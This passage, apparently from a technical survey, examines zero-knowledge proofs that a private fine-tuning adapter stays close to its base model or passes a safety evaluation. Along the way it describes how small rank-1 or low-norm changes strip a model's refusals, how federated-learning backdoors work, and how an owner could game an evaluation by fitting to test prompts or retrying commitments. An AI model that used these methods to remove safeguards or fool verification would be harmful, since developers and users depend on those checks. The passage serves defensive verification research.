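However, the sum of squares could wrap around. Modulo 101, the update (10, 1) has squares 100 and 1, which add up to zero, so a client could pass off this large update as one with norm zero. Lycklama and colleagues therefore also require a range proof for each entry. If the limit on the norm is 3, every entry of a valid update is at most 3 in absolute value, so the range proofs exclude no valid update. The squares of two such entries add up to at most 18, which is too small to wrap around.

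For an update of 262,000 parameters, a strong machine took 157 seconds to create the proof and a weak one took 514 seconds. The client uploaded 75 MB, 72 times the size of the plain update, and the server needed about 20 seconds per client to check the proof. The proving time, upload size and checking time all grow in proportion to the number of parameters. A rank-16 adapter on 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 has 8.4 million parameters, so its proof would take the strong machine about 84 minutes, with an upload of 2.4 GB.

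Much of that upload is unnecessary for an adapter. RoFL needs a separate commitment to every number because the server has to add different clients' updates entry by entry. A developer checking a single adapter has no updates to add together, so one short commitment to the whole adapter is enough.

Lycklama and colleagues also tested two ways to reduce the work of proving. When the limit applies to the largest single entry instead of the norm, the server can check a random sample of entries, chosen after the client commits. This cut the proof time for 262,000 numbers from 154 seconds to 9. Sampling can't work for a norm limit, because one unchecked entry could make the sum of squares wrap around. For norm limits, they restricted training to a smaller set of directions, so the proof had to cover fewer numbers. On an image classifier with 273,000 weights, this reduced the time per round from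 an estimated 2,250 seconds to 208, but accuracy fell from 85% to 82%.

*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) instead has the clients check each other. Each client splits its update and a proof about it into shares and sends one to every other client. The clients test their shares, and the server combines the results with an error-correcting code, which tolerates wrong answers from malicious clients. The method supports any check that additions and multiplications can express, and it removes bad updates instead of abandoning the round. With 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, training a classifier of handwritten digits took 2.4 seconds per round. But the guarantee holds only if fewer than about a third of the clients are malicious. An adapter's owner and a developer have no other participants to do this checking unless they bring in independent checkers.

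### Proving the rank

For low-rank drift, Shang and colleagues turn the matrices into polynomials. The entry in row i and column j, counting from zero, becomes the coefficient of XⁱYʲ. Take the factors B = (1, 2)ᵀ, a column, and A = (3, 0), a row. Their product BA has rows (3, 0) and (6, 0), so its polynomial is 3 + 6X. It splits into a polynomial in X alone and a polynomial in Y alone:

3 + 6X = (1 + 2X) × 3

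Any matrix of rank r is a sum of r such products. The prover commits to the weights and to the r pairs of polynomials. The verifier then picks a random point and checks that the two sides agree there. At X = 5 and Y = 7, for example, both sides above equal 33. If the prover had increased the last entry of the drift by 1, the left side would gain a term XY and equal 68. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the polynomials have degree at most 8,190, so a false claim passes with probability at most 8,190 divided by the prime. This is negligible for a 255-bit prime.

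Unlike the norm proof, this argument works, but the protocol as written leaks in the same way as the toy check on the fine-tuner, because the prover reveals the values at the random point. The same fix applies.

Rank modulo a prime can also be lower than ordinary rank. The matrix with rows (10, 1) and (−1, 10) has rank 2, but its determinant is 101, so modulo 101 it has rank 1. This can't happen with 8-bit weights, a rank limit of 16 and a 255-bit prime, because the determinants are too small, but a prover could exploit it with a 31-bit prime such as Sable's. Range proofs on the entries of B and A prevent this exploit, as long as the ranges are narrow enough that no entry of BA can wrap around.

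Rounding is a bigger practical problem. Suppose B = (2, 3)ᵀ and A = (0.2, 0.4). Their product has rank 1, with rows (0.4, 0.8) and (0.6, 1.2). If the holder adds this product to a base matrix of whole numbers and rounds the result, the drift becomes a matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 1), which has rank 2. In a large matrix, the rounding errors usually have full rank. An honest fine-tuner who merges an adapter into the base weights and saves them in a standard format would therefore fail the rank check. The prover could instead show that every merged weight is within half a rounding step of the corresponding entry of W + BA, but that takes a range proof for all 16.8 million entries.

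Keeping the adapter separate avoids the problem. If the prover commits to B and A themselves and the public statement includes their dimensions, those dimensions limit the rank of BA, so it needs no further proof.

### The norm of a low-rank adapter

Commitments to B and A also make an exact norm proof cheap. The squared Frobenius norm of a matrix D is the trace of DᵀD, where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries and DᵀD is the transpose of D times D. For D = BA this is the trace of AᵀBᵀBA. Moving the first factor of a product to the end doesn't change the trace, so

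‖BA‖² = trace((BᵀB)(AAᵀ))

Both BᵀB and AAᵀ are r by r matrices, however large the layer is. With B = (1, 2)ᵀ and A = (3, 0), they are the single numbers BᵀB = 1 + 4 = 5 and AAᵀ = 9, whose product is 45. Summing the squared entries of BA directly gives the same result, since its nonzero entries are 3 and 6, and 9 + 36 = 45.

A rank-2 example shows why whole matrices are necessary. If B gains a second column (0, 1)ᵀ and A gains a second row (1, 1), then BᵀB has rows (5, 2) and (2, 1), and AAᵀ has rows (9, 3) and (3, 2). Because both matrices are symmetric, the trace of their product is the sum of the products of their matching entries: 45 + 6 + 6 + 2 = 59. The full drift has rows (3, 0) and (7, 1), and the squares of its entries also add up to 59. Separate norms for each of the adapter's two parts would miss the two 6s, which come from the overlap between the parts.

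To use this formula in a proof, the prover would first commit to B and A and show that their entries are in the allowed range. It would then commit to the two small matrices and use sumcheck to prove that they are the correct products. Finally, it would prove that the sum of the products of their matching entries is below the square of the limit, without revealing the sum.

For a rank-16 adapter on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, computing the two small matrices takes about 2.1 million multiplications, compared with 268 million to compute BA and another 16.8 million to square its entries. The result is exact, so the verifier can accept every adapter within the drift limit and reject every one above it, apart from errors introduced by the cryptography.

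Overflow or unfixed scaling factors could still undermine the proof. With entries up to 127 in size, the squared norm can reach 1.1 × 10¹⁸. This fits within a 64-bit prime but is far too large for Sable's 31-bit one, so the prover would have to split the number into pieces. The statement must also fix every scaling factor, both LoRA's and the integer model's. If the owner could choose these after the proof, a small BA could produce a large drift.

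The norm and rank of BA depend only on B and A, so an adapter's owner could also prove that both are within their limits without seeing the base weights W, for example when the base model is closed. The verifier would still need assurance that the system adds this adapter, and no other change, to the intended base.

A developer might care less about the total size of the drift than about its largest effect on any input. The spectral norm measures this as the greatest length BAx can have when x has length 1. Its square is the largest eigenvalue of the product of the same two small matrices. Proving a limit on an eigenvalue takes more steps than proving a limit on a sum. However, the spectral norm is never larger than the Frobenius norm, so a limit on the Frobenius norm also applies to the spectral norm.

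### Proving that few weights changed

The sparse construction adds a step to the toy check from the introduction to hide which weights changed. The prover commits to a list with a 1 for each changed position and a 0 for each unchanged one. For the toy drift of (0, 4, 0, 0), the list is (0, 1, 0, 0). The prover then proves that the list contains only zeros and ones, that it has no more ones than permitted, and that the declared drift is zero wherever the list has a 0. The random check shows that the declared drift is the whole drift.

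Sparsity limits don't suit LoRA, since BA usually changes nearly every entry of W. They are a better fit for methods that change a few rows of a table, such as prefix tuning, which trains a short sequence of artificial tokens to place before the user's text. Shang and colleagues measured their sparse proofs with a limit of 100 changes. A 20-token prefix in a model of width 4,096 has 81,920 numbers, so it would fit that limit only if each changed row counted as one change.

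### Whether short proofs require structure

Shang and colleagues argue that short proofs are possible only because these drift classes have structure. To show this, they consider drift that may change a fixed fraction of the n weights in any way. They link it to a problem in which Alice and Bob each hold a list of n bits, and one must send the other a single message that lets the recipient tell whether the lists differ in few places or many. The length of this message is known to be at least proportional to n. They claim that a shorter closeness proof could serve as the message, contradicting this bound.

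The argument fails as written. One party has to compute the proof from both lists of weights, but each party has only one list. The formal model also lets the verifier see both W and W′. The verifier can therefore count the changed weights itself, so an empty proof satisfies every requirement in the definition.

When the weights are secret, a commitment shorter than the weights must fit many different sets of weights. A prover with unlimited computing power could find another set that fits, so soundness can hold only against provers with limited power. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that their bound doesn't apply to proofs of that kind, which include zkSNARKs. A developer can therefore still get a short proof for an unusual limit, if the prover can do the computation.

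### Reported costs

The abstract of Shang and colleagues' paper mentions GPT-2 fine-tuning, but the evaluation section gives figures for a 7-billion-parameter transformer, the image classifier ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network. The tests ran on a server with a 32-core processor, 512 GB of memory and one A100 graphics card.

| Type of proof | Size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Norm, one layer | 20–40 KB | 14 ms |
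| Rank 8, one matrix | 4–10 KB | 5 ms |
| 100 changed weights, one block | 3–5 KB | 9 ms |
| Whole 7-billion-parameter model | 3.8 MB | 310 ms |

Generating the proof took 8.2 minutes for the whole model, 12 seconds for ResNet-50 and 0.8 seconds for the small network. The whole-model proof combines thousands of smaller ones. Checking these one by one would take at least ten seconds, so the total checking time of 310 milliseconds depends on checking them in batches.

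For comparison, Shang and colleagues put the size of a general zkSNARK for the same purpose at more than 1 GB. This is implausible as a proof size, because zkSNARK proofs are short by definition. Lycklama and colleagues measured proofs of 192 bytes with Groth16, a widely used zkSNARK whose proofs are the same size for any statement. They found that generating the proofs was slow. For 8,192 numbers, Groth16 took 610 seconds, while RoFL's own method took 5.5 seconds with the same commitments.

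The norm figures are also for a check that, by the calculation above, accepts drifts well over the limit. A sound version with thousands of projections would be larger and slower. The rank figures are more useful, but a phone owner who keeps an adapter separate from its base would need a proof about only the adapter, not all 7 billion weights.

### Choosing the limit

Shang and colleagues suggest setting the norm limit by running the intended kind of fine-tuning several times and allowing two to three times the drift observed. They suggest setting the rank limit to the rank used in training, or twice that if the developer doesn't know the training method. With a norm limit of three times normal drift, their projection check would reliably reject only drifts of about fifteen times normal or more.

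Separate limits can allow a larger total drift. If each of 100 matrices has its own limit of 1, the norm of the total drift can reach 10. Shang and colleagues also allow chains of proofs, in which each new version of a model stays close to the previous one. After ten updates, the norm and rank of the drift from the original can each be ten times the limit for a single update. A developer worried about the total change should require a proof against the original base model.

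Federated learning offers some evidence on what norm limits achieve. The main concern there was an attack called model replacement, in which a malicious client trains a hidden behaviour, or backdoor, into its copy of the model and scales up its update to overwhelm everyone else's. In tests by Lycklama and colleagues, one client among 30 or 40 could install a backdoor in a single round by multiplying its update by 30 or 100. The backdoor made a classifier read the digit 7 as 1, or label green cars as birds. A norm limit stopped this attack, even when the attacker adapted to the limit.

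The limit was much less effective against patient attackers who targeted rare inputs. One attacker taught the model to misread sevens written in the European style, and another taught it to label pictures of one airline's planes as trucks. With one malicious client taking part in every round, the first backdoor worked half the time after 75 rounds and the second after 500, although every update stayed within the limit. Adding a pattern of pixels to ordinary images made them rare enough for the same attack to work. Lycklama and colleagues attribute this to models needing to memorize rare examples. A limit strict enough to prevent these attacks would also stop the model from learning legitimate rare cases.

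Lycklama and colleagues still recommend norm limits for federated learning, because few attackers can take part in every round when there are hundreds of thousands of devices. The limit works mainly by ensuring that honest clients outweigh the malicious one, and it weakened as the attackers' share grew. When they controlled 27% of the clients in the digit test, or half in the other test, even backdoors on common inputs worked more than half the time. An adapter's owner produces the entire change to the base model and can train for as many steps as they like, with no honest updates to dilute the result. A norm limit on an adapter must therefore be small enough to prevent harmful changes on its own, including changes that remove the model's refusals.

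## What closeness says about refusals

A closeness proof doesn't answer the developer's question, because a small change in the weights can change which word the model chooses and so whether it refuses. Suppose that after a harmful request, the word that would open a refusal scores 10.2 and the word "Sure" scores 10.0. An adapter that adds 0.3 to the score for "Sure" can turn the refusal into an answer, because the rest of a reply tends to follow from its opening. A limit on drift guarantees refusals only if it keeps the scores from changing enough to close that gap.

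### Bounding the change in output

For one layer, the spectral norm of the drift D limits how far the output can move. If the norm is 0.01, then Dx is at most 1% as long as the input x, so the output moves by at most 1% of the input's length. Later layers can amplify this movement. The *Lipschitz bound* of a function limits how much it can stretch the distance between two inputs. For a matrix, the smallest such bound is the spectral norm. For a chain of layers, the product of the layers' bounds is a bound for the whole chain.

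A transformer adds the result of each block to the block's input, giving x + f(x). Even if f never stretches a difference, the sum can double it. Take 32 such blocks, an input of length 1, and drift that moves each block's output by at most 1% of the length of its input. The first block's error is at most 0.01, but 31 later blocks could each double it, to about 21 million. Including the errors from the other blocks, the bound is

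2.01³² − 2³² ≈ 743 million

We can't use this bound to draw any conclusion about a gap of 0.2 between two scores. The bound would be below 1 only if each block's drift were below about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹, which is smaller than the error from storing the weights in a 16-bit format.

Real models behave far better than this worst case, but multiplying norms cannot prove it. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 145 million parameters while limiting the norm of every weight matrix. They also had to change the architecture, because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz bound. With a Lipschitz bound of 10, their model predicted 21% of next tokens correctly, compared with 39% for an ordinary model. A model that matched the ordinary one had a bound of 10²⁶⁴, although its largest internal value on a batch of 393,000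 tokens was only 160.

Their bound is for changes to the input, but it also applies to drift, because changing an early layer changes the input to later layers. Although better methods can tighten such bounds, *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) notes that computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient general method for computing it. A bound that covers only one prompt could be much tighter, but the developer could learn more by having the owner prove what the adapted model replies to that prompt.

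### A guarantee that relies on noise

A different argument does give a guarantee for drift in any direction. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, add random noise with standard deviation σ to every weight and consider the average share of harmful requests that the noisy model handles safely. If two models differ by much less than the noise, the noise makes them hard to tell apart, so their averages must be close. When the share is p before fine-tuning, it is afterwards at least

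Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖drift‖/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

For Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, Chen and colleagues established a share of at least 90% at σ = 0.003. With these values, the formula guarantees a share of at least 61% for a drift of norm 0.003 and at least 2% for a drift of norm 0.01. The guaranteed share falls below 50% at a norm of about 0.004.

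So a provable limit on drift can imply that a model keeps refusing, but this limit is too small for practical use. In *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026), ordinary fine-tuning of the similarly sized Llama 3.1-8B for a classification task produced a drift of more than 2, over 500 times the limit. The guarantee also applies only to the noisy model, so a phone would have to add the noise every time it ran the adapter.

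### Random drift and targeted drift

Noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 on 7 billion weights has a total norm of about 250. The Qwen model usually stays safe under random drift of this size, but the guarantee holds only up to a norm of 0.004. The two differ so much because random noise spreads over all 7 billion dimensions, so its typical size along any one direction chosen in advance is only 0.003. Testing a model with random noise therefore reveals little about what happens when someone chooses the direction.

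*Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) introduced the term *safety basin* for the region around a model's weights in which random changes leave its safety intact. Chen and colleagues confirmed the pattern on newer models and found a much smaller basin in a Mistral model than in the Llama and Qwen models. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) reports that even weight noise and quantization, which stores weights with fewer digits, can weaken standard safety training. A developer therefore can't assume that one model's tolerance for such changes carries over to another.

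When Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction instead of drawing one at random, the basin disappeared, and a short step was enough to ruin all the abilities they measured. Fine-tuning fell between these extremes. The direction of an official Qwen model update resembled the random ones, while fine-tuning on general instructions left a narrower safe range. After ten steps of training on harmful data, safety collapsed along the resulting direction, but scores for mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up, so ordinary quality tests would not catch the change.

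### How little drift removes refusals

In a 2023 experiment by Qi and colleagues, cited by Chen and colleagues, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on ten harmful examples raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.8% to 88.8%. Lu and colleagues varied the proportion of harmful examples in a set of 1,000. An undefended Llama model gave harmful replies to 68% of unseen harmful requests when the set included 50 harmful examples, and to 74% when it included 300. A rule that allowed only a few harmful examples would therefore accomplish little, even if the owner could prove they had followed it.

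Lu and colleagues also tested the size of the drift directly by fine-tuning Llama 3.1-8B on harmful examples with a penalty for moving away from the original weights. Between step 60 and step 600, the distance from the original weights went from 0.90 to 0.88, but the share of harmful replies rose from 8% to 73%. Training had moved the weights to a different point at about the same distance. Training on the harmless classification task without a penalty moved the weights more than twice as far.

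This is a serious problem for the limit that Shang and colleagues suggest, which is two to three times normal drift. With a normal drift of 2, the limit would be at least 4, and the harmful model would pass with less than a quarter of the permitted drift. The experiment shows that harmful drift can be smaller than harmless drift, but it used one model, an automatic judge of harmfulness and a penalty instead of a hard cap. Lu and colleagues also did not look for the smallest distance at which harmful training still works.

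Rank limits don't protect refusals either. According to *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025), Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction in a model's internal values largely controls refusals, and Wei and colleagues found that year that safety depends on a few directions in the weights. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes how removing the refusal direction from a model's output weights reliably disables its safeguards. Removing one direction from a matrix's output is a rank-1 change, so any rank limit that allows changes at all would allow it.

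Lu and colleagues obtained a similar result by training. They restricted each update to rank 1 and fixed its input direction at random, which left far less freedom than an ordinary adapter has. All eight trials restored harmful behaviour, and in each one more than 65% of replies were harmful.

A lower rank may even be worse in some cases. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) examines emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. In a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, the share of coherent prose answers that were misaligned fell from 15.8% to 3.1% as the adapter's rank rose from 1 to 64. Smaller models did not show this pattern. *SPQR* (2025) found the opposite effect in image generators, where raising the rank from 4 to 16 worsened the loss of safety. Neither study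 measured refusals by a language model, but together they suggest that rank has no fixed relation to safety.

The number of changed weights is also a poor guide to whether a model will refuse. *SafeEvo* (2026) compares two ways of training models to refuse, one that updates weights in a previously identified refusal circuit and one that updates the same number of random weights. For Llama-3-8B, attacks succeeded 5.5% of the time after the first kind of training and 20.3% after the second. The difference was smaller but in the same direction for a Qwen model (11.3% and 19.8%) and a Mistral model (5.4% and 12.6%). A sparsity proof would not distinguish the two versions of each model, because both change the same number of weights.

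An owner may also weaken refusals without meaning to. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) cites several studies in which harmless training data had this effect. So an honest owner with a valid closeness proof could still have an unsafe adapter.

### What a norm limit can still do

A norm limit prevents an owner from replacing the model with an unrelated one and calling it an adapter. It can also make harmful fine-tuning less effective. Lu and colleagues tested Lisa, a training method that keeps the weights close to the original, on data containing 5% to 30% harmful examples. The average share of harmful replies fell from 70% to 56% for Llama, from 69% to 35% for Qwen and from 68% to 58% for Gemma. Each model still complied with at least a third of the harmful requests on average.

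To set a stricter limit, a developer could attack its own base model under various norm limits and choose a value below the smallest drift at which refusals fail. For Llama 3.1-8B, the results of Lu and colleagues imply a limit below 0.88. Many honest adapters would have to shrink to fit, which would reduce their accuracy on some tasks. Lisa hardly affected accuracy on a sentiment task (94.3%, compared with 94.6% for ordinary fine-tuning), but it reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems from 83% to 72%.

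The experiment would also show only that the developer's own attacks failed. If someone later found an attack that needed half as much drift, every proof issued under the old limit would still be valid but would no longer be evidence of safety. The developer would have to repeat the work for each new version of the base model. And because the margin is so small, the developer would need an exact norm proof instead of the random-projection check.

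### Limiting drift in particular directions

Since the direction of drift matters more than its size, a developer could limit drift only along safety-related directions. Some evidence suggests that such directions exist. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) constructs a safety direction by training a model on safety preferences and danger directions by training it on harmful data. Moving the weights along these directions changes the model's safety steadily. *AsFT* (2025) similarly finds that a model stays safe when its weights move far along the direction of its original safety training, but soon becomes unsafe when they move along a harmful one.

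Safe LoRA, a method for repairing adapters, uses this idea. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* describes it as deriving a set of safety directions from the weights before and after safety training. Safe LoRA then compares each adapter update with its projection onto those directions (the part of the update that lies along them) and keeps only the projection if the two differ too much. The method needs no training data.

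A proof could enforce a related rule cheaply, because the component of the drift along a known direction is a linear function of the drift. For an output direction u of length 1, the component of BA is the row (uᵀB)A, and its squared length is

(uᵀB)(AAᵀ)(uᵀB)ᵀ

Suppose again that B = (1, 2)ᵀ and A = (3, 0), and that u is the first output direction, (1, 0)ᵀ. Then uᵀB = 1 and AAᵀ = 9, so the squared length of uᵀBA is 9. This matches the first row of BA, (3, 0), which has length 3. For a rank-16 adapter on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, computing uᵀB takes 65,536 multiplications. The norm proof already supplies the 16 by 16 matrix AAᵀ, so the rest takes only a few hundred more. Rounding B to whole numbers would disturb an exact zero, so the developer should allow a small component along u.

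The developer could use such a calculation to enforce a *blocklist*, which limits drift along listed directions, or an *allowlist*, which permits drift only along listed directions. If the directions on an allowlist are perpendicular, the owner would prove compliance by subtracting the drift's squared lengths along them from its squared norm and showing that the remainder is small.

### An owner who trains around the limit

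A blocklist containing the refusal direction would stop an owner from removing that direction from the output weights. But to guarantee refusals, it would have to cover every way of disabling them. Arditi and colleagues showed that removing one direction is enough to disable refusals, but a harmful adapter might instead stop the model from recognizing a request as harmful, so that the refusal mechanism is never triggered.

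The eight random trials suggest that harmful routes are plentiful. The resulting updates were almost perpendicular to each other, with cosine similarities below 0.01, so no single blocked direction could lie close to all of them. If a developer blocks 100 of a matrix's 4,096 input directions, a random input direction has on average only 2.4% of its squared length in the blocked part, and an owner can remove that part and keep the rest. But the trials left the output direction free, so they don't directly test a blocklist of output directions such as the refusal direction.

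In another experiment, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on harmful data while penalizing changes to a single layer's internal values on harmful requests. More than half of the replies were still harmful when that layer was between the 2nd and the 30th of 32. They attribute this to later layers rebuilding the harmful content. Blocking the refusal direction in some layers could fail in the same way.

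A check that blocks movement along the direction of the original safety training would not help much either. *AsFT* reports a cosine similarity of about 10⁻⁴ between that direction and a harmful one, lower than for random directions. A harmful adapter could therefore pass the check without its owner trying to evade it.

An allowlist excludes nearly all of these routes, including most random directions. But harmful training can also use the permitted directions. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues tested this on five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025). They derived candidate safety directions from the weight changes caused by general alignment or by specific safety training. Then they fine-tuned the models on either mathematics problems or harmful examples and kept only the part of each update that lay along the candidate directions.

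Both kinds of update had about the same share of their squared norm along these directions. Keeping that part preserved more mathematical skill than keeping an equally large part along random directions, but it also preserved more harmfulness. When Ponkshe and colleagues removed the candidate directions from an update trained on a mix of both kinds of data, harmfulness and mathematical skill fell together. They conclude that these directions strongly affect behaviour in general and are not specific to safety.

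Such filtering can still help against an owner who doesn't plan for it. *CSULoRA* (2026) weakens the parts of a finished adapter that fit poorly with the original safety training, which substantially reduces successful attacks while preserving most of the adapter's usefulness. According to the paper, however, its safety directions may be incomplete or mixed with unrelated learning. An owner who knows the allowlist can also train within it from the start, leaving the check nothing to remove. Ponkshe and colleagues filtered their updates only after training, so their results probably understate what such an owner could achieve.

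Lu and colleagues' most effective constraint kept the model's final internal values, from which it computes the score of each possible next token, close to the original model's on eight harmful requests during fine-tuning. When harmful examples made up 10% of the training data, 6% of replies to unseen harmful requests were harmful, compared with 71% without the constraint. In their setting, the provider controls the training and can impose this constraint. The owner of a private adapter controls their own training, so the developer could only check the final internal values afterwards, which requires a proof that covers running the model. An owner who knew the eight requests could also train the adapter to behave well on those and comply with other harmful requests. The developer would therefore have to choose the requests after the owner had committed to the weights.

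## Proving an evaluation result without showing the weights

Unlike a closeness proof, an evaluation proof is about how the adapted model behaves. The prover shows that there are matrices A and B that meet three conditions. First, they match the published commitment c. Second, the base model W, run with this adapter on the prompts x₁, …, xₙ and the random seeds r₁, …, rₙ, gives the replies y₁, …, yₙ. Third, the judge J, a fixed rule or model that labels each reply safe or unsafe, labels at most k of these replies unsafe.

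In symbols, the owner proves that they know A, B and a random string s for which

- Commit(A, B; s) = c
- yᵢ = F(W, A, B, xᵢ, rᵢ) for every i from 1 to n
- J(x₁, y₁) + … + J(xₙ, yₙ) ≤ k

F is the integer model, and J equals 1 for an unsafe reply and 0 for a safe one. A, B and s stay secret, and the replies can be kept secret too. Everything else is public.

A dishonest owner can change anything that the statement leaves out. Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *VRMaaS* with ordinary inference proofs for two small models. The proofs still passed when attached to a different request, different numerical settings or a different model commitment, because the statement didn't include these details. They failed only when the researchers altered the proof itself or the output. For an adapter, the statement should therefore also fix the base model version, the lookup tables, the rule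 for ending a reply and any instructions placed before every prompt.

### From the commitment to the published score

The protocol has seven steps:

1. The owner commits to A and B and enters the commitment in a public register that records the time.
2. A public source of randomness, which nobody can predict or control, publishes its next number. This number selects n prompts from a large pool and fixes the seed for each reply.
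3. The owner runs the integer model with the adapter and stores the replies.
4. The owner proves that the base model and the committed adapter produce each stored reply.
5. The owner proves the judge's verdict on each reply.
6. The owner proves that the verdicts add up to at most k.
7. The owner publishes the proofs and the public parts of the statement, and anyone can check them.

To prove that at most k replies were unsafe without revealing the total, the owner shows that every hidden verdict is 0 (safe) or 1 (unsafe) and that k minus their sum lies between 0 and k. For example, if k is 2 and the arithmetic is modulo 101, three unsafe replies give 2 − 3 = −1, which is 100 modulo 101 and out of range. Without the check on individual verdicts, the owner could cancel an unsafe reply by entering −1 for a safe one.

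The owner has to commit before the draw because they could otherwise fit the adapter to the test prompts. *zkLLMPoT* uses the same order, but with an auditor in place of the random source. The auditor decides what to measure, the trainer commits to the weights, and the auditor then chooses the test texts. This convinces the auditor, but anyone else has to trust that the auditor didn't show the trainer the texts in advance.

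In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) use public, timestamped random bits to fix the order in which a model sees its training data. They note that a hash function could replace these bits. But choosing test prompts by hashing only the commitment would be unsafe. Suppose an adapter gives harmful replies to 30% of the prompts in the pool, and it passes if it gives at most 20 harmful replies to 100 test prompts. With a random draw, it would pass 1.6% of the time. If the draw depends only on the commitment, the owner can keep changing the random string s used in the commitment and computing the new draw until the adapter passes, which would take about 60 tries on average. The soundness of the proof system would not prevent this, because the final proof would be of a true statement.

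Even with a public random source, the owner could register 60 commitments to the same adapter and publish only the successful result. The register should therefore show all of an owner's attempts and count any draw without a proof as a failure.

### A general system for small models

In 2024, South and colleagues used EZKL to build a general system for proving evaluation results. EZKL accepts any model in ONNX, a common file format, and produces a large proving key for the model's owner and a small verification key for everyone else. The owner runs the model on the test set as usual, rounds the inputs and outputs, and generates a proof for each test item. Every proof contains the same hash of the weights, which shows that one set of weights produced all the answers. Rounding can change the outputs by a few percent, so the owner should check the rounded model's score before spending time on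 the proofs.

The simplest of the three ways to combine the proofs is to put them all in one archive. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, the archive for the whole test set took up less than 100 MB. Because the archive includes the model's answers, anyone can use them to calculate other scores. For example, an auditor could find that a face recognition model with good overall accuracy does worse on some groups of people. But a competitor could also use the answers to train a copy of the model.

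An aggregation circuit checks all the proofs inside one larger proof. The basic version still reveals every output and adds computation, so South and colleagues recommend it mainly for posting results on a blockchain. A custom aggregation circuit also calculates the score inside the proof and reveals only the score. But someone has to write such a circuit for each kind of test, and others have to check that it calculates the score correctly.

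Proving an evaluation result is harder when the generated text is hidden. For HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, the circuit would have to check that the tokens are in the right order and that the resulting program runs correctly. A safety test with hidden replies has the same structure, except that a judge assesses the replies instead of a program being run.

The table gives the cost of one inference proof for a range of models that South and colleagues tested.

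| Model | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to check | Proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 30 | 0.1 s | 0.01 s | 715 KB |
| Simple neural network | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 0.02 s | 14 MB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 390 MB |
| LSTM, an older kind of text model | 29,000 | 35 s | 0.10 s | 4.1 GB |
| Image generator (decoder only) | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 0.42 s | 16 GB |
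| nanoGPT, a transformer | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 219 GB |

The transformer took much longer than the image generator, which has four times as many parameters, because proving time depends on the number of operations. For the two text models, each proof covers only one token. At 46 minutes per token, a 100-token reply from nanoGPT would take one machine about 77 hours, though several machines could share the work.

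These language models were very small. The nanoGPT model had about 1/500 as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2. South and colleagues ran it on a sample of HumanEval but reported only the computing resources the proofs required, not a score. None of their tests involved refusals.

### Challenging later replies

South and colleagues use a strategy they call "predict, then prove" to catch a provider that serves different weights from the ones it tested. The provider answers first and proves the answer later if challenged. With each answer, it stores the input, the output and the hash of the weights, which adds almost no overhead. The customer can challenge an answer at random or because it looks suspicious. The provider fails the challenge if it can't produce a proof with the same weight hash as the evaluation.

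If a provider uses a cheaper model for a tenth of its replies, 44 random challenges will expose it with 99% probability. This assumes that the committed model would not have given the same replies.

Because proofs are expensive, the customer might pay for each challenge and receive a reward if the provider fails it. South and colleagues suggest a reward of c/p, where c is the cost of a proof and p is the probability of a random audit. This formula makes more sense if p is the probability that an audit exposes a cheat. If one reply in 50 comes from the wrong model, a customer needs 50 challenges on average to find one, so a reward of 50 times the cost of a proof would cover those challenges.

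Customers can also ask for a new evaluation of the old commitment. This would be useful if someone found a new way to get harmful replies after the adapter passed its test. The new evaluation takes as much computation as any other of the same size.

### Larger models

Proof systems can now handle models large enough to have safety training. *Maverick* (2026) cites results for FlashProve on Llama 4, whose weights take up about 400 GB. Proving one token after a prompt of 1,024 tokens took 58.8 seconds on an H100 graphics card, and checking the proof took about 21 seconds. The proving time was about 1/47 of what South and colleagues reported for nanoGPT, although they didn't use graphics cards.

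*zkLLMPoT* comes closest to a safety evaluation of a secret language model. For a 512-token text, it estimates proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The estimates are sums of separate timings for each operation on synthetic numbers, so they don't come from evaluating a trained model.

*zkLLMPoT* proves the model's loss on a given text, which is low when the model gives high probability to each word. To test refusals, an auditor could supply harmful prompts together with written refusals and ask for the loss on the refusals. Each text needs only one pass through the model, with no reply to generate or judge. The paper lists such a safety check as a possible use but doesn't report one.

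Loss is a rough guide to refusals. Suppose a model gives 60% probability to the first word of the auditor's refusal and 40% to "Sure". Its loss on that word is −ln 0.6, or 0.51. If the probabilities are reversed, the loss is 0.92. A model that always picks the most likely word would refuse in the first case and comply in the second, but an average over hundreds of words could easily hide the difference. A model that refuses in different words would also have a high loss, even though it is safe. A proof about generated replies is therefore better evidence, although it takes more work.

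A test with hundreds of prompts requires hundreds of proofs, and the weights must stay secret across all of them. Sable could expose one matrix of a rank-16 adapter after about 150 proofs. In FlashProve-Next, Song uses fresh randomness in each proof to hide every value that depends on the weights, so the bound on leakage doesn't depend on how many proofs the owner makes.

### Publishing or hiding the replies

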